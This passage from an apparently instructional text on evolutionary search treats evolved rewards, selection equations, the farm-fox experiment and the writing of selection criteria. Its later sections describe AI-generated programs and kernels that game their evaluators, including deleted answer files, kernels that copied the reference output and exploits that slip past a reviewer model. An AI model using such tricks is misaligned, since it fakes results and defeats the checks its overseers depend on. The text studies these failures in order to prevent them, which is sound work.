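Once a few candidates in a population pursue the intended goal, the designer needs to know whether the selection criterion will make that goal more common, and how quickly. Two lines of research partly answer this. In work on evolved rewards, researchers study agents that learn during their lives and look for the internal reward that would give a particular learner the highest fitness. Quantitative genetics, the theory behind animal and plant breeding, predicts how much the average of a measured trait will change in one generation.

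### Agents that inherit a reward

Some agents inherit their goals indirectly, through an internal reward that they learn to maximize. *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1991) describes an early system of this kind, set in a simulated grid world with plants to eat and predators to avoid. Each agent inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network rated how good the agent's current situation was, using weights that evolved across generations but stayed fixed during each agent's life. The action network chose the agent's moves. It began with inherited weights, which a form of gradient training adjusted during the agent's life. If the rating rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move, and if the rating fell, less likely.

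These agents reproduced when they had gathered enough energy, without anyone scoring them, and their offspring inherited their genes but nothing they had learned. Populations that combined evolution with learning survived better than those with only one.

Ackley and Littman followed one successful population far past the planned end of the simulation, until it died out. They found that well-adapted inherited behaviour can shield a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. If agents run from predators from birth, an evaluation network that rates predators favourably does them little harm, so mutation can slowly degrade the network. The same could happen to maze agents that avoid marked squares by instinct. Their internal reward for avoiding those squares could decay without visibly changing their behaviour until the mazes changed and the agents had to learn from that reward again.

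### The best reward for a limited learner

It may seem obvious that selection should favour an internal reward that copies the selection criterion. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that it often does not. They define the optimal reward for a learning agent *A* as

R* = argmax_R E_{E∼P} E_{h∼⟨A(R),E⟩} [F(*h*)]

To evaluate a reward *R*, we give it to the learner and run the agent for its whole lifetime in an environment *E* drawn from the distribution *P*. This produces a history *h* with fitness F(*h*). The reward's score is the average fitness over many such environments, and R* is the reward with the highest score. The candidates include the fitness-based reward, which rewards the agent for exactly what F measures, so R* scores at least as high as that reward and can score much higher.

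In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step it was not hungry. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each assigning values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The best gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but those agents drank so much that they ate too little.

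A second experiment shows how large the difference can be. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, an agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could see only when standing on the same square. Once it ate the worm, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent built a model of the world from experience and planned with it, but the model was based on the false assumption that only what the agent could currently see mattered. The reward had two parts, one for eating and one for taking actions the agent had not taken recently in the same place.

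| Internal reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random, because its faulty model predicted food where there was none and the agent got stuck. The best reward was mostly for novelty, which kept the agent searching the corridors systematically.

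An inherited reward can even encourage behaviour that has no use yet. In another of these experiments, food came in closed boxes, but the boxes stayed empty for the first half of each agent's life of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a slightly higher reward for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with this reward function spent their early lives playing with the boxes, so when food appeared, they already knew where to find it and how to get it.

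Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, attribute these results to the learner's limits. They reused the three corridors, but let the agent see the worm and varied how many moves ahead it could plan. An agent that could not plan at all moved randomly whatever its reward. An agent that could plan eight moves ahead, the most it ever needed, did as well as possible with a reward only for eating. The novelty bonus helped between these extremes, and at some depths it helped at least as much as planning two more moves ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that the pattern is general, and that a learner without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from the designer's.

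A designer can therefore use the formula to guess what selection will favour. The best reward depends on the learner, the environments and the fitness function together, and it encourages whatever this learner would otherwise fail to do in these environments. If the maze agents learn slowly, selection may favour a reward for entering new corridors, or for reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. An agent that learns such a reward perfectly has a proxy goal, even though the reward raises its fitness.

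Improving the learner can also make its inherited reward outdated. If a designer gives the foraging agent good eyesight and deeper planning but keeps a reward that puts most of the weight on novelty, the agent might keep wandering when it could walk straight to the worm. Sorg and colleagues searched for a new best reward at each planning depth, so their results don't show how much an outdated reward would hurt performance. It seems wise to search for the reward again whenever the learning algorithm changes.

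These experiments used searches over a handful of numbers, with no evolving population, and the learners stored their knowledge in tables or simple models instead of neural networks. They show where selection would lead if it explored the space of rewards thoroughly, but a real search may not get there.

### Evolved rewards in larger systems

The Capture the Flag agents of Jaderberg and colleagues combined evolved rewards with large neural networks. Each agent's reward rule was a table **w** with one entry for each of the game's 13 point values. Gradient descent trained the policy to raise J_inner, while evolution changed the table to raise J_outer:

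J_inner = E[Σ_t γᵗ **w**(ρ_t)]  and  J_outer = P(the agent's team wins)

Here ρ_t is the number of points received at step *t*, and γ is slightly below one, which makes later rewards count for less. In the optimal-reward formula, winning was the fitness and the gradient-trained network was the learner. When population-based training replaced a weak agent with a copy of a stronger one, it copied the reward table too. Each copied reward or setting then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, and the agent played 1,000 games before it could change again.

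An agent trained by self-play with winning as its only reward learned nothing, because it was rewarded too rarely. One rewarded with the game's standard points improved but levelled off below strong human players, while the full system, which evolved its rewards, went well past them. That gap can't be attributed to evolved rewards alone, because the full system also trained a population of agents together and used a different network with memory on two timescales.

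Under the copying rule, a weak agent receives both its rival's policy and its rival's reward. A reward can therefore spread because it was copied along with a good policy, even if it did nothing to produce that policy. This makes it harder to infer goals from the surviving rewards. Biologists call the same effect hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it is near a useful one on the same chromosome.

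Unlike Capture the Flag, where the designers fixed what counted as success, the environment in Bailey's *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) has no set measure of success. Simulated creatures called Ents feed, exchange goods and reproduce in a small physical world. Each inherits from its mother a set of reward coefficients and an expectation of how much reward each coefficient will bring over time. When it becomes a parent, it passes on versions of both that it has revised based on its own experience. Ents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning. In the experiments, the population abandoned a harmful behaviour that its initial reward encouraged and did more of a helpful one. It also responded appropriately to new items.

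This is a success for Bailey, who wants to model living systems, but it should worry a designer who wants a particular goal to last. If a maze population worked this way, and going round marked squares left agents with less energy for offspring, the agents could remove the reward for avoidance that the designer gave their ancestors.

In *Habitats*, Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026) evolve rewards in the form of short programs that a language model writes and modifies. Reinforcement learning trains a fresh policy on each new reward. The method then scores every policy on every reward, and a reward survives if the policy trained on it earns more from it than any other policy in the population and more than random behaviour. In a card environment and three simulated control tasks, the final populations' behaviour was 1.8 times as diverse as in a simpler version without a second language model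 to plan the changes. The resulting policies were also useful building blocks for ten card tasks not used in the search.

The survival rule favours rewards that an agent can learn within the training budget and that no neighbour happens to satisfy better, whether or not anyone wants the resulting behaviour. A reward for trampling marked squares would survive as easily as a reward for avoiding them, provided both were equally learnable. Anyone using such a method to build a library of skills would have to filter the rewards by some other standard before using them.

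### How fast a goal spreads

Evolved-reward experiments show the direction of selection but say little about its speed. For that, the most general tool is an equation from Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, and a later extension of it. Let *z* be any trait of a parent, *w* its number of offspring and δ the difference between the parent's trait and the average of its offspring. A bar marks a population average. Because a parent with *w* offspring counts *w* times in the next generation, the new average trait is E[*w*(*z* + δ)]/w̄. Subtracting the old average and multiplying by w̄ gives

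w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*δ)

The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if agents with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is the effect of faulty or biased copying. The equation follows from the definitions, so it holds for networks, programs and foxes.

For a goal, *z* can be 1 if an agent goes to the cheese wherever it is and 0 if it heads for the corner. Suppose 20% of the maze agents are cheese-seekers and have 1.2 offspring on average, while corner-runners have 0.95, so the overall average is 1. Suppose also that mutation turns 5% of the cheese-seekers' offspring into corner-runners and never does the reverse. The selection term is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and the copying term is 0.2 × 1.2 × (−0.05) = −0.012. They sum to 0.028, so the share of cheese-seekers rises from 20% to 22.8%.

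If the cheese lies in the corner of every maze, both kinds of agent score alike and the selection term is zero on average. Mutation then decides the outcome, and in this example the share of cheese-seekers falls from 20% to 19%. A criterion that cannot tell two goals apart therefore still leaves one of them to win, usually the one that mutation produces more easily. Bailey's Ents are an extreme case of the second term, because parents deliberately change what they pass on. Their rewards could shift even if every Ent had the same number of offspring. (Biologists also apply the equation to groups as well as individuals, which becomes relevant when agents control their own reproduction.)

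If mutation is rare and the advantage stays constant, the ratio of cheese-seekers to corner-runners is multiplied by 1.2/0.95, or about 1.26, in each generation. Starting from one agent in a hundred, cheese-seekers make up half the population after about 20 generations and 99% after another 20. With an advantage of only 1%, reaching half takes more than 460 generations, and in a population of a hundred, chance would probably outweigh such a small advantage. Even with a 5% advantage, a single mutant has only about a 10% chance of founding a lasting lineage, under the usual assumptions about random variation in offspring numbers.

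Most traits vary by degree, and breeders use a simpler formula for them, the *breeder's equation*:

R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the trait's average among the chosen parents minus its average in the whole population. R is the response, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next. The heritability h² is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on. In animals that reproduce sexually, h² includes only the variation due to genes that act additively, because reproduction breaks up combinations of genes. A copied network passes on its combinations of weights intact, so h² includes all the variation due to its weights.

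Heritability is below one even with perfect copying, because an agent's score also depends on luck. Suppose the number of pieces of cheese agents collect in twenty mazes has a variance of 8, with 4 due to differences between agents and 4 due to which mazes they got. Then h² is 4/8 = 0.5. If the best fifth of the agents collect 4 pieces more than average, their offspring will collect only 2 more than average. Testing each agent in forty mazes and halving the total reduces the variance due to luck to 2 and raises h² to 0.67. The best fifth would then exceed the average by only about 3.4 pieces, because luck contributes less to their scores, but their offspring would exceed it by 2.3.

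### When one trait drags another along

A maze agent's cheese collection and its avoidance of marked squares probably depend on some of the same weights. An agent that goes round marked squares takes longer routes and may run out of time. Lande (1979), in *Quantitative Genetic Analysis of Multivariate Evolution*, extended the breeder's equation to several traits at once:

Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in each trait's average over one generation. The matrix G has the inherited variance of each trait on its diagonal and the inherited covariances between traits elsewhere. The *selection gradient* β, which is unrelated to gradient descent, lists how strongly each trait raises or lowers reproductive success when the other measured traits stay fixed. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, showed how to estimate β by regressing relative fitness (an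 individual's number of offspring divided by the average) on all the traits together.

Suppose the two traits are the number of pieces of cheese an agent collects in twenty mazes and the number of marked squares it goes round, and suppose

G = [[4, −1.5], [−1.5, 3]]

The negative entries mean that agents with a greater inherited ability to collect cheese tend to be worse at avoiding marked squares. If the designer selects on cheese alone with β = (0.5, 0), each extra piece of cheese raises an agent's expected number of offspring by half the population average. In one generation, the average amount of cheese collected rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2 pieces, and the average number of marked squares avoided falls by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is called a *correlated response*. After four generations at this rate, the agents would collect 8 more pieces of cheese and avoid 3 fewer marked squares, even though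 the selection criterion did not reward stepping on them.

To hold avoidance steady, the designer must also select for it. If *b* is the strength of that selection, avoidance changes by −0.75 + 3*b*, which is zero when *b* = 0.25. The change in cheese is then 2 − 1.5 × 0.25 = 1.625.

| Selection gradient β (cheese, avoidance) | Change in cheese | Change in avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | +2 | −0.75 |
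| (0.5, 0.25) | +1.625 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | +1.25 | +0.75 |

Holding avoidance steady reduces progress on cheese by about 19%. This figure is the square of the genetic correlation between the traits, −1.5/√(4 × 3) = −0.43. With a correlation of −0.9, the reduction would be 81%, and the designer might do better to look for a different starting population than to keep selecting.

The 19% figure applies when an extra piece of cheese always affects reproduction equally strongly, but designers more often fix the share of agents to keep. If luck plays no part in the scores, selecting on cheese alone with β = (0.5, 0) corresponds to keeping roughly the best 38%. If the designer keeps the same share but protects avoidance by giving it half the weight of cheese in the score, the gain at this level of correlation is 1.80 pieces, only 10% less than when selecting on cheese alone.

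A designer can apply the same calculation more directly to goals. Falconer (1952), in *The Problem of Environment and Selection*, suggested treating one character measured in two environments as two characters. The designer could measure separately how much cheese agents collect when it lies in the usual corner and when it lies elsewhere. If the first measure has an inherited variance of 4 and its covariance with the second is only 0.8, selection of strength 0.5 in the usual mazes adds 2 pieces there and 0.4 elsewhere. Most of the apparent progress would then come from getting better at reaching the corner. A covariance near zero would be an early sign that the search was building a proxy goal.

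The designer can estimate G by taking a sample of parents, making several mutated offspring from each and testing them all in fresh mazes. The pattern of resemblance among offspring of the same parent, across both traits, gives the variances and the covariance. An animal breeder would need years to collect such data, but a maze designer can collect it overnight and repeat any test. The work grows quickly with the number of traits, though, because G has three separate entries for two traits and 210 for twenty.

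### The farm-fox experiment

The best-known attempt to change an animal's attitude to people by selection began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes for tameness near Novosibirsk. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes the design and the first forty years. The founders were 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a commercial fur farm in Estonia. Every month, experimenters offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it, then sorted the foxes into classes when they reached sexual maturity at seven or eight months. The least tame foxes fled or bit, the next group accepted handling without showing friendliness, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined.

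Typically, no more than 5% of the male foxes and about 20% of the females became parents. The experimenters gave them no training and little contact with people, so that tameness would reflect inheritance as much as possible. They kept an unselected population for comparison and later bred a separate line for aggression.

By the sixth generation, Trut and colleagues had to add an "elite" class for foxes that sought out human contact, whimpering for attention and licking the experimenters like dogs. Elite foxes made up 18% of the pups in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes. Ecoffet and colleagues cite this experiment to show that breeders have a strong influence. It is good evidence because the founders' ancestors had evolved in the wild, without being selected to suit humans.

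The breeder's equation predicts the direction of this change but overestimates its speed. Trut estimates that about 35% of the variation in the foxes' defensive response is genetic (h² = 0.35). If the trait is normally distributed, the top 5% of males and top 20% of females average 1.73 standard deviations above the mean, so the population should have moved by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. On the same scale, the rise in elite foxes from 18% to 35% is a shift of only about 0.5 standard deviations over ten generations, less than a tenth of the predicted rate.

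That comparison is rough, since it assumes that the scale kept the same width and that the breeders chose strictly by tameness, when they also had to avoid inbreeding. The scoring is probably another reason. Once many foxes reached the top class, the classes could not show which were tamest, so some of the selection became random. The same happens when many maze agents tie for the best score. A designer should use the breeder's equation to forecast only a generation or two, and check the forecast against what happens.

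The foxes are also the usual example of correlated response. Belyaev selected only on behaviour, but the tame population became more likely to have white patches, curled tails and other features common in domestic animals. In Trut's figures, 12.4% of the tame foxes had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.71% of the unselected ones, and 9.4% had a curled tail, compared with 0.83%. Floppy ears, often mentioned in popular accounts, were almost equally rare in both groups (0.23% and 0.17%).

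Many biologists saw these changes as part of a "domestication syndrome", a set of traits that appears in mammals when people select for tameness. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The "Domestication Syndrome" in Mammals*, proposed that these traits may appear together because tame animals have fewer or less active neural crest cells. These embryonic cells help to form pigment cells, parts of the skull and ears, and the adrenal glands, which drive the stress response. This would create covariances between tameness and appearance in the G matrix of Lande's equation.

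Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, disputed both the example and the syndrome. They traced the founders to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Records from those farms already showed friendly foxes and white-spotted coats, so some of the features attributed to Belyaev's selection predated it. They also found that researchers defined the syndrome inconsistently and that few domestic species clearly showed all of it. Trut, Kharlamova and Herbeck (2020), in *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes*, replied that the island's farm foxes were very different from the tame foxes of Novosibirsk.

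The objection about ancestry weakens the claim that the traits were new, but it does not by itself explain why they became more common in the selected population than in the unselected one. A genetic link with tameness would explain the difference. Chance might also explain it, because a few founders' coat patterns can spread through a small breeding population regardless of selection. Data from one selected population cannot distinguish these explanations, and Belyaev had no estimate of G from which to predict how often a white star should appear. The evidence that tameness itself responded to selection is much stronger.

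A designer of maze agents can settle such questions more easily. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running a search for a while and then splitting it into independent copies with different random seeds. If avoidance of marked squares declines in nearly all the copies where agents are selected for cheese, but not in copies where agents reproduce at random, then selection for cheese is the probable cause. If it declines in some and rises in others, the probable cause is chance.

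### Where the equations fail

The most immediate problem is that G changes, because selection uses up the variation it acts on. In the maze example without luck, keeping the 38% of agents with the most cheese raises the average by 2 pieces. If copying is exact, keeping the best 38% of their descendants adds only about 1.1 more. A search that keeps the best tenth removes 83% of the variance in its criterion in one round. After that, most of the variation comes from new mutations, so the covariances that matter are the ones the variation operator creates. A matrix estimated from the starting population can be out of date almost immediately, and even the sign of a covariance may change.

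β can change as well. In Habitats, a reward that survived one generation may die in the next because a newcomer's policy happens to score higher on it, although the reward and its own policy have not changed at all. The same is true of maze agents that compete for the same cheese. Heading straight for the nearest piece may pay when few agents do it and fail when all of them do. The Price equation still describes each generation correctly, but it can't predict the next one without a model of how the agents affect one another.

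The equations also require measurable traits. If an unmeasured trait affects both cheese collection and reproduction, the regression assigns its effect to the measured traits, and β is wrong. Goals are especially hard to measure because they show mainly in situations the agent has not yet met. Measured avoidance in familiar mazes could stay constant while the agents shifted from avoiding marked squares to following memorized safe routes. The designer can read inherited rewards directly, but because of hitchhiking and shielding, those rewards may have little to do with current behaviour.

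Large jumps cause a different kind of error. Δz = Gβ assumes that offspring resemble their parents roughly linearly, and extrapolating it over many generations assumes that small inherited changes have proportionate effects. But a small change in an inherited reward can produce a very different policy. In the experiment with food and water, fitness peaked sharply at a thirst penalty of 0.04, and a somewhat larger penalty could turn a competent forager into an agent that neglected food for water. When a language model rewrites half a program in one edit, the offspring can differ even more from its parent. In such a search, the designer learns more from testing new candidates than from extrapolating the averages of their ancestors.

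## Writing the selection criterion

The designer has to write the selection criterion, which the breeder's equation takes as given. Usually the designer picks something a program can count, such as cheese collected minus marked squares crossed, and hopes that a high count means good behaviour. When it does not, the result is reward hacking. Lehman notes that practitioners usually respond by patching the criterion and running the search again. They rarely publish these fixes because they make them before the experiment proper.

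### Four cases from evolutionary search

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers on mailing lists for surprising results and published 32 of them. In the four below, evolution produced the candidates without gradient training.

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small networks that moved them. Fitness was a creature's average speed over the ground during a ten-second life. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like motion, but he got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to get further. The trick was easy to see in a replay, and Sims removed it by letting each creature settle before the program measured its speed.

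Peter Krcah later selected similar creatures for jumping. Fitness was at first the greatest height of the creature's centre of gravity, and some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed fitness to how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scores improved almost tenfold, so Krcah looked at the creatures and found long poles with a few heavy blocks on top. Each kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, so that the foot swung high into the air without a jump.

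The GenProg system repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, with fitness equal to the number of tests the program passes. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which counts as sorted. In another, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to it and every other candidate, although the programs were still broken.

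In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and programs scored better for causing less mechanical stress. Near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, so Feldt suspected a fault in the simulator. The winning programs applied so much force that the number was too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero.

In three of these cases, the first sign of an exploit was a score that rose too far or too fast. An exploit that adds only a few points would not produce that sign. People also tend to submit their most striking stories, so the collection shows that reward hacking takes many forms but not how often it occurs.

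### Evolved code that skipped the work

When a language model writes the mutations, exploits can be more elaborate. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), 11 mathematicians ran over 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve, and one mathematician found that a candidate program had created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant.

The best-documented case is a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that speeds up GPU kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics processor. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Gradient-trained language models receive up to five earlier kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose four new ones. An evaluator compares each kernel's output with a reference program's and times the kernel. Selection acts only on the kernels, and favours the faster ones among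 those that pass the comparison. The system matched or beat the standard version on 186 of the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of at least 50 times on a few.

Outside users soon tried the kernels, and the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that one on Twitter had found some of them to be bogus. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company admitted, four days after the date on its paper, that a "memory exploit" had let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The evaluator was vulnerable to this because it ran the reference program before the candidate, so a candidate could pick up the finished answer, as *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out. *KernelBench v0.1*, by the benchmark's makers at the Stanford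 Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes kernels that compute nothing and pass because the evaluator looks for their output in memory that already holds the reference answer.

A follow-up by the same company, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), made the size of the effect clearer. An improved search got an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but only 1.49 times without the tasks that had loopholes. Single exploits had produced apparent speedups of 50 to 120 times.

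Physical limits offer a check that doesn't depend on the evaluator. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates that Nvidia's H100 chip needs at least 0.138 milliseconds to multiply two 4096 × 4096 matrices at 16-bit precision. A kernel that appears to finish sooner has not done the multiplication. Similarly, the maze designer could work out the shortest route to the cheese and reject any agent that seems to arrive in fewer moves.

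Such failures are common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studied agents that revise code step by step against visible tasks, while the researchers held back a more realistic set. The visible score improved but the held-back score did not in 73.8% of the kernel optimizations and 46.8% of the optimizations on a benchmark of algorithm problems. These figures include ordinary overfitting as well as outright tricks.

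It isn't clear whether better language models are more likely to exploit the selection criterion. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, found that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often when they evolved programs for packing circles into a square. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found that weaker models had larger gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests across 30 programming tasks. These results may be compatible because the studies measure different things. In *SpecBench*, the visible tests check one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine features, so a model that can't make the features work together shows a gap even if it isn't exploiting the tests. Weaker models probably fail this way more often, while stronger models are better at finding ways to exploit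 the evaluator.

### Why a larger search finds more flaws

If a fraction *p* of new candidates exploits some flaw in the criterion, the chance that at least one of *n* candidates does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 1/1,000, this probability is about 10% for 100 evaluations, 63% for 1,000 and 99.995% for 10,000. A designer who inspects 100 random candidates by hand will probably miss a flaw that a search of 10,000 will almost certainly find.

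A single exploit can take over a population. Suppose a population has 1,000 members and the best 100 each leave ten offspring. If one member has an exploit that scores higher than every honest member, and its offspring inherit it, there are 10 copies in the next generation, 100 in the one after and 1,000 in the third, which is the whole population. Patching individual flaws in the criterion may not help much. If the criterion has five flaws, each exploited by one in 1,000 candidates, and four are fixed, a search of 10,000 candidates is still nearly certain to find the fifth.

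Evolution can also find exploits that random sampling would almost never hit. Suppose an exploit needs two mutations, each with a 1/1,000 chance of occurring. Independent sampling needs about a million attempts on average to get both at once. But if the first mutation alone raises the score, selection preserves it and the second can arise among its descendants, which takes about 2,000 attempts in total. It therefore helps if the selection criterion doesn't reward partial exploits.

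Criteria can also fail through ordinary error. Suppose scores and true values are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7. The best-scoring of 100 candidates then scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, but its true value is only 0.7 × 2.5, or about 1.8, standard deviations above. Part of the winning score comes from luck or irrelevant skill, because choosing the highest score favours candidates with plenty of both. With a perfect measure, the designer would do equally well with only 16 candidates.

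Under these assumptions, a larger search still helps, though less than the scores suggest. This no longer holds when the search can find rare exploits. In the last column of the table, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores every honest candidate but has a true value two standard deviations below the mean.

| Candidates | Average top honest score | Its true value | Chance of an exploit | Winner's true value, exploits included |
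|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 63% | −0.4 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | −2.0 |

A designer who watches only the scores sees steady progress down the table. An imperfect score needn't mislead the designer this way. In Wahi's example, the score is too high by the same amount for every candidate, so the right candidate still wins. The outcome depends on whether the errors are largest among the candidates that selection favours.

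Treating a search as a single draw from a fixed pool is a reasonable simplification when a language model writes the candidates. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) found that independent sampling often matches evolutionary search while generating far less text. Both kinds of error occur in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The evolved programs improved less on test data than their scores during the search had suggested, and the researchers also encountered reward hacking. To reduce noise, they evaluated each program with several random seeds. If this raises the correlation from 0.7 to 0.9, the best of 100 candidates is worth about 2.3. Reaching that value with a correlation of 0.7 would take nearly 1,000 candidates.

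Running a search for longer doesn't reliably correct reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, the share of optimizations with gains only on the visible tasks rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Zhao and colleagues tried three rules for choosing which version of a program to develop further, and none removed the gap between performance on visible and hidden tasks. Always keeping the best-scoring version produced the largest gap with one coding agent, but with another it produced a smaller gap than tree search did.

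### Adding a safety requirement

The maze designer cares about two things, cheese and marked squares, and can combine them in several ways. Take three agents that have each run through twenty mazes:

| Agent | Cheese | Crossings | Score with penalty 1 | Score with penalty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasty | 20 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| Middling | 14 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Careful | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A *weighted penalty* subtracts a fixed number of points for each crossing. The hasty agent wins with a penalty of 1 and the careful one with a penalty of 2. A designer who wants the middling agent as a compromise cannot select it with any penalty, because that agent beats the careful one only if the penalty is below 4/3 and the hasty one only if the penalty is above 2.

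A penalty lets the search pass through imperfect candidates on the way to good ones. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a member of the AlphaEvolve team recommended a high penalty for incomplete geometric constructions for this reason. But a candidate may gain more from a violation than the penalty subtracts. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, advises raising the penalty's weight substantially when this happens. If the weight is very high, though, selection may favour standing still early in the search, when every active agent makes mistakes. With a penalty of 10, an agent that collects 8 pieces of cheese and crosses one marked square scores −2, while an agent that never moves scores 0.

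A *hard constraint* bars any candidate that violates it from reproducing, whatever its score. In the evolutionary part of *Frontis-MA1* (2026), only programs with a positive reward can be parents for improvement or crossover (combining two programs), and the rest go to a separate debugging step. *Code Evolution for Control* (2026) comes close to outright rejection by giving the minimum fitness to any control program that crashes or attempts an invalid action. With a hard constraint, the search loses whatever was good in the rejected candidates. If only one early maze agent in 1,000 never crosses a marked square, a batch of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no eligible parent. The few that qualify may be agents that hardly move. The designer can start with a lenient limit and tighten it as the population improves.

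Hard constraints fail when the check misses something. An agent that crosses a marked square in 5% of mazes has a 36% chance of completing twenty mazes without a crossing, but only a 0.6% chance of completing a hundred without one. Ishibashi and colleagues use a second language-model agent to read each program and bar suspected hacks from the parent pool. Suppose such a reviewer catches 80% of exploits. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, one in 5,000 is an exploit that the reviewer misses, and a search of 10,000 candidates has an 86% chance of accepting at least one. The reviewer would have to catch 99% of exploits to bring that chance down to 10%. Exploits that get through also have offspring, which tend to inherit whatever fooled the reviewer.

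A constraint works only if the evaluator enforces it. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), the search evolved programs that decide which items a language model should drop from a limited memory. Two of the winning programs kept everything. The interface required a limited set, but the evaluator didn't count the items. A probe that inspected the returned items revealed the fault, and the researchers added the count. Google Cloud suggests telling the language model that violations are "invalid regardless of score", but this can only supplement enforcement by the evaluator. A better approach is to put the important parts out of the language model's reach. Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a file the model cannot see. The evaluator in *Progress over Points* (2025) sets the training and validation data at run time, which overrides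 any change a candidate made to them.

A third option keeps the two measures separate. One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The program keeps all agents that no other agent dominates, which together form the *Pareto front*. All three agents in the table are on it, including the middling one, so the designer can see the possible trade-offs before choosing between cheese and safety. Selection weakens as the designer adds measures, because the front grows quickly. If the measures are unrelated, about 7 of 1,000 candidates are on the front with two measures and about 160 with five. An agent with a false cheese count of 1,000 is also on the front, however many squares it tramples, because no other agent scores as high on cheese. It does not displace the agents with accurate counts, as it would under a single score, but someone still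 has to notice and remove it.

With a *"good enough" threshold*, every agent that collects at least 10 pieces of cheese and crosses at most 3 marked squares has the same chance of reproducing. Lehman mentions such satisficing methods as a possible remedy for side effects, which may often come from extreme optimization. The method removes the reward for an absurdly high score. If a tenth of the honest candidates pass and one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, exploits make up only about 1% of the parents. (Some searches apply a similar rule to environments.)

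This protection is temporary if exploits pass more reliably than honest agents. Suppose all of an exploit's offspring pass but only half of an honest agent's. The ratio of exploits to honest agents then doubles each generation, and exploits outnumber honest agents after seven generations. A threshold also lowers performance. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, a random choice from the top tenth is worth 1.2 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100. Once most of the population passes, progress stops until the designer raises the threshold.

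These methods work better in combination. A designer might use a hard constraint for anything a program can check exactly, such as a crossed square, and a threshold for the cheese count, since nobody needs the highest possible count. A penalty better suits minor faults that the designer is willing to trade off, such as taking a few extra steps.

### People as selectors

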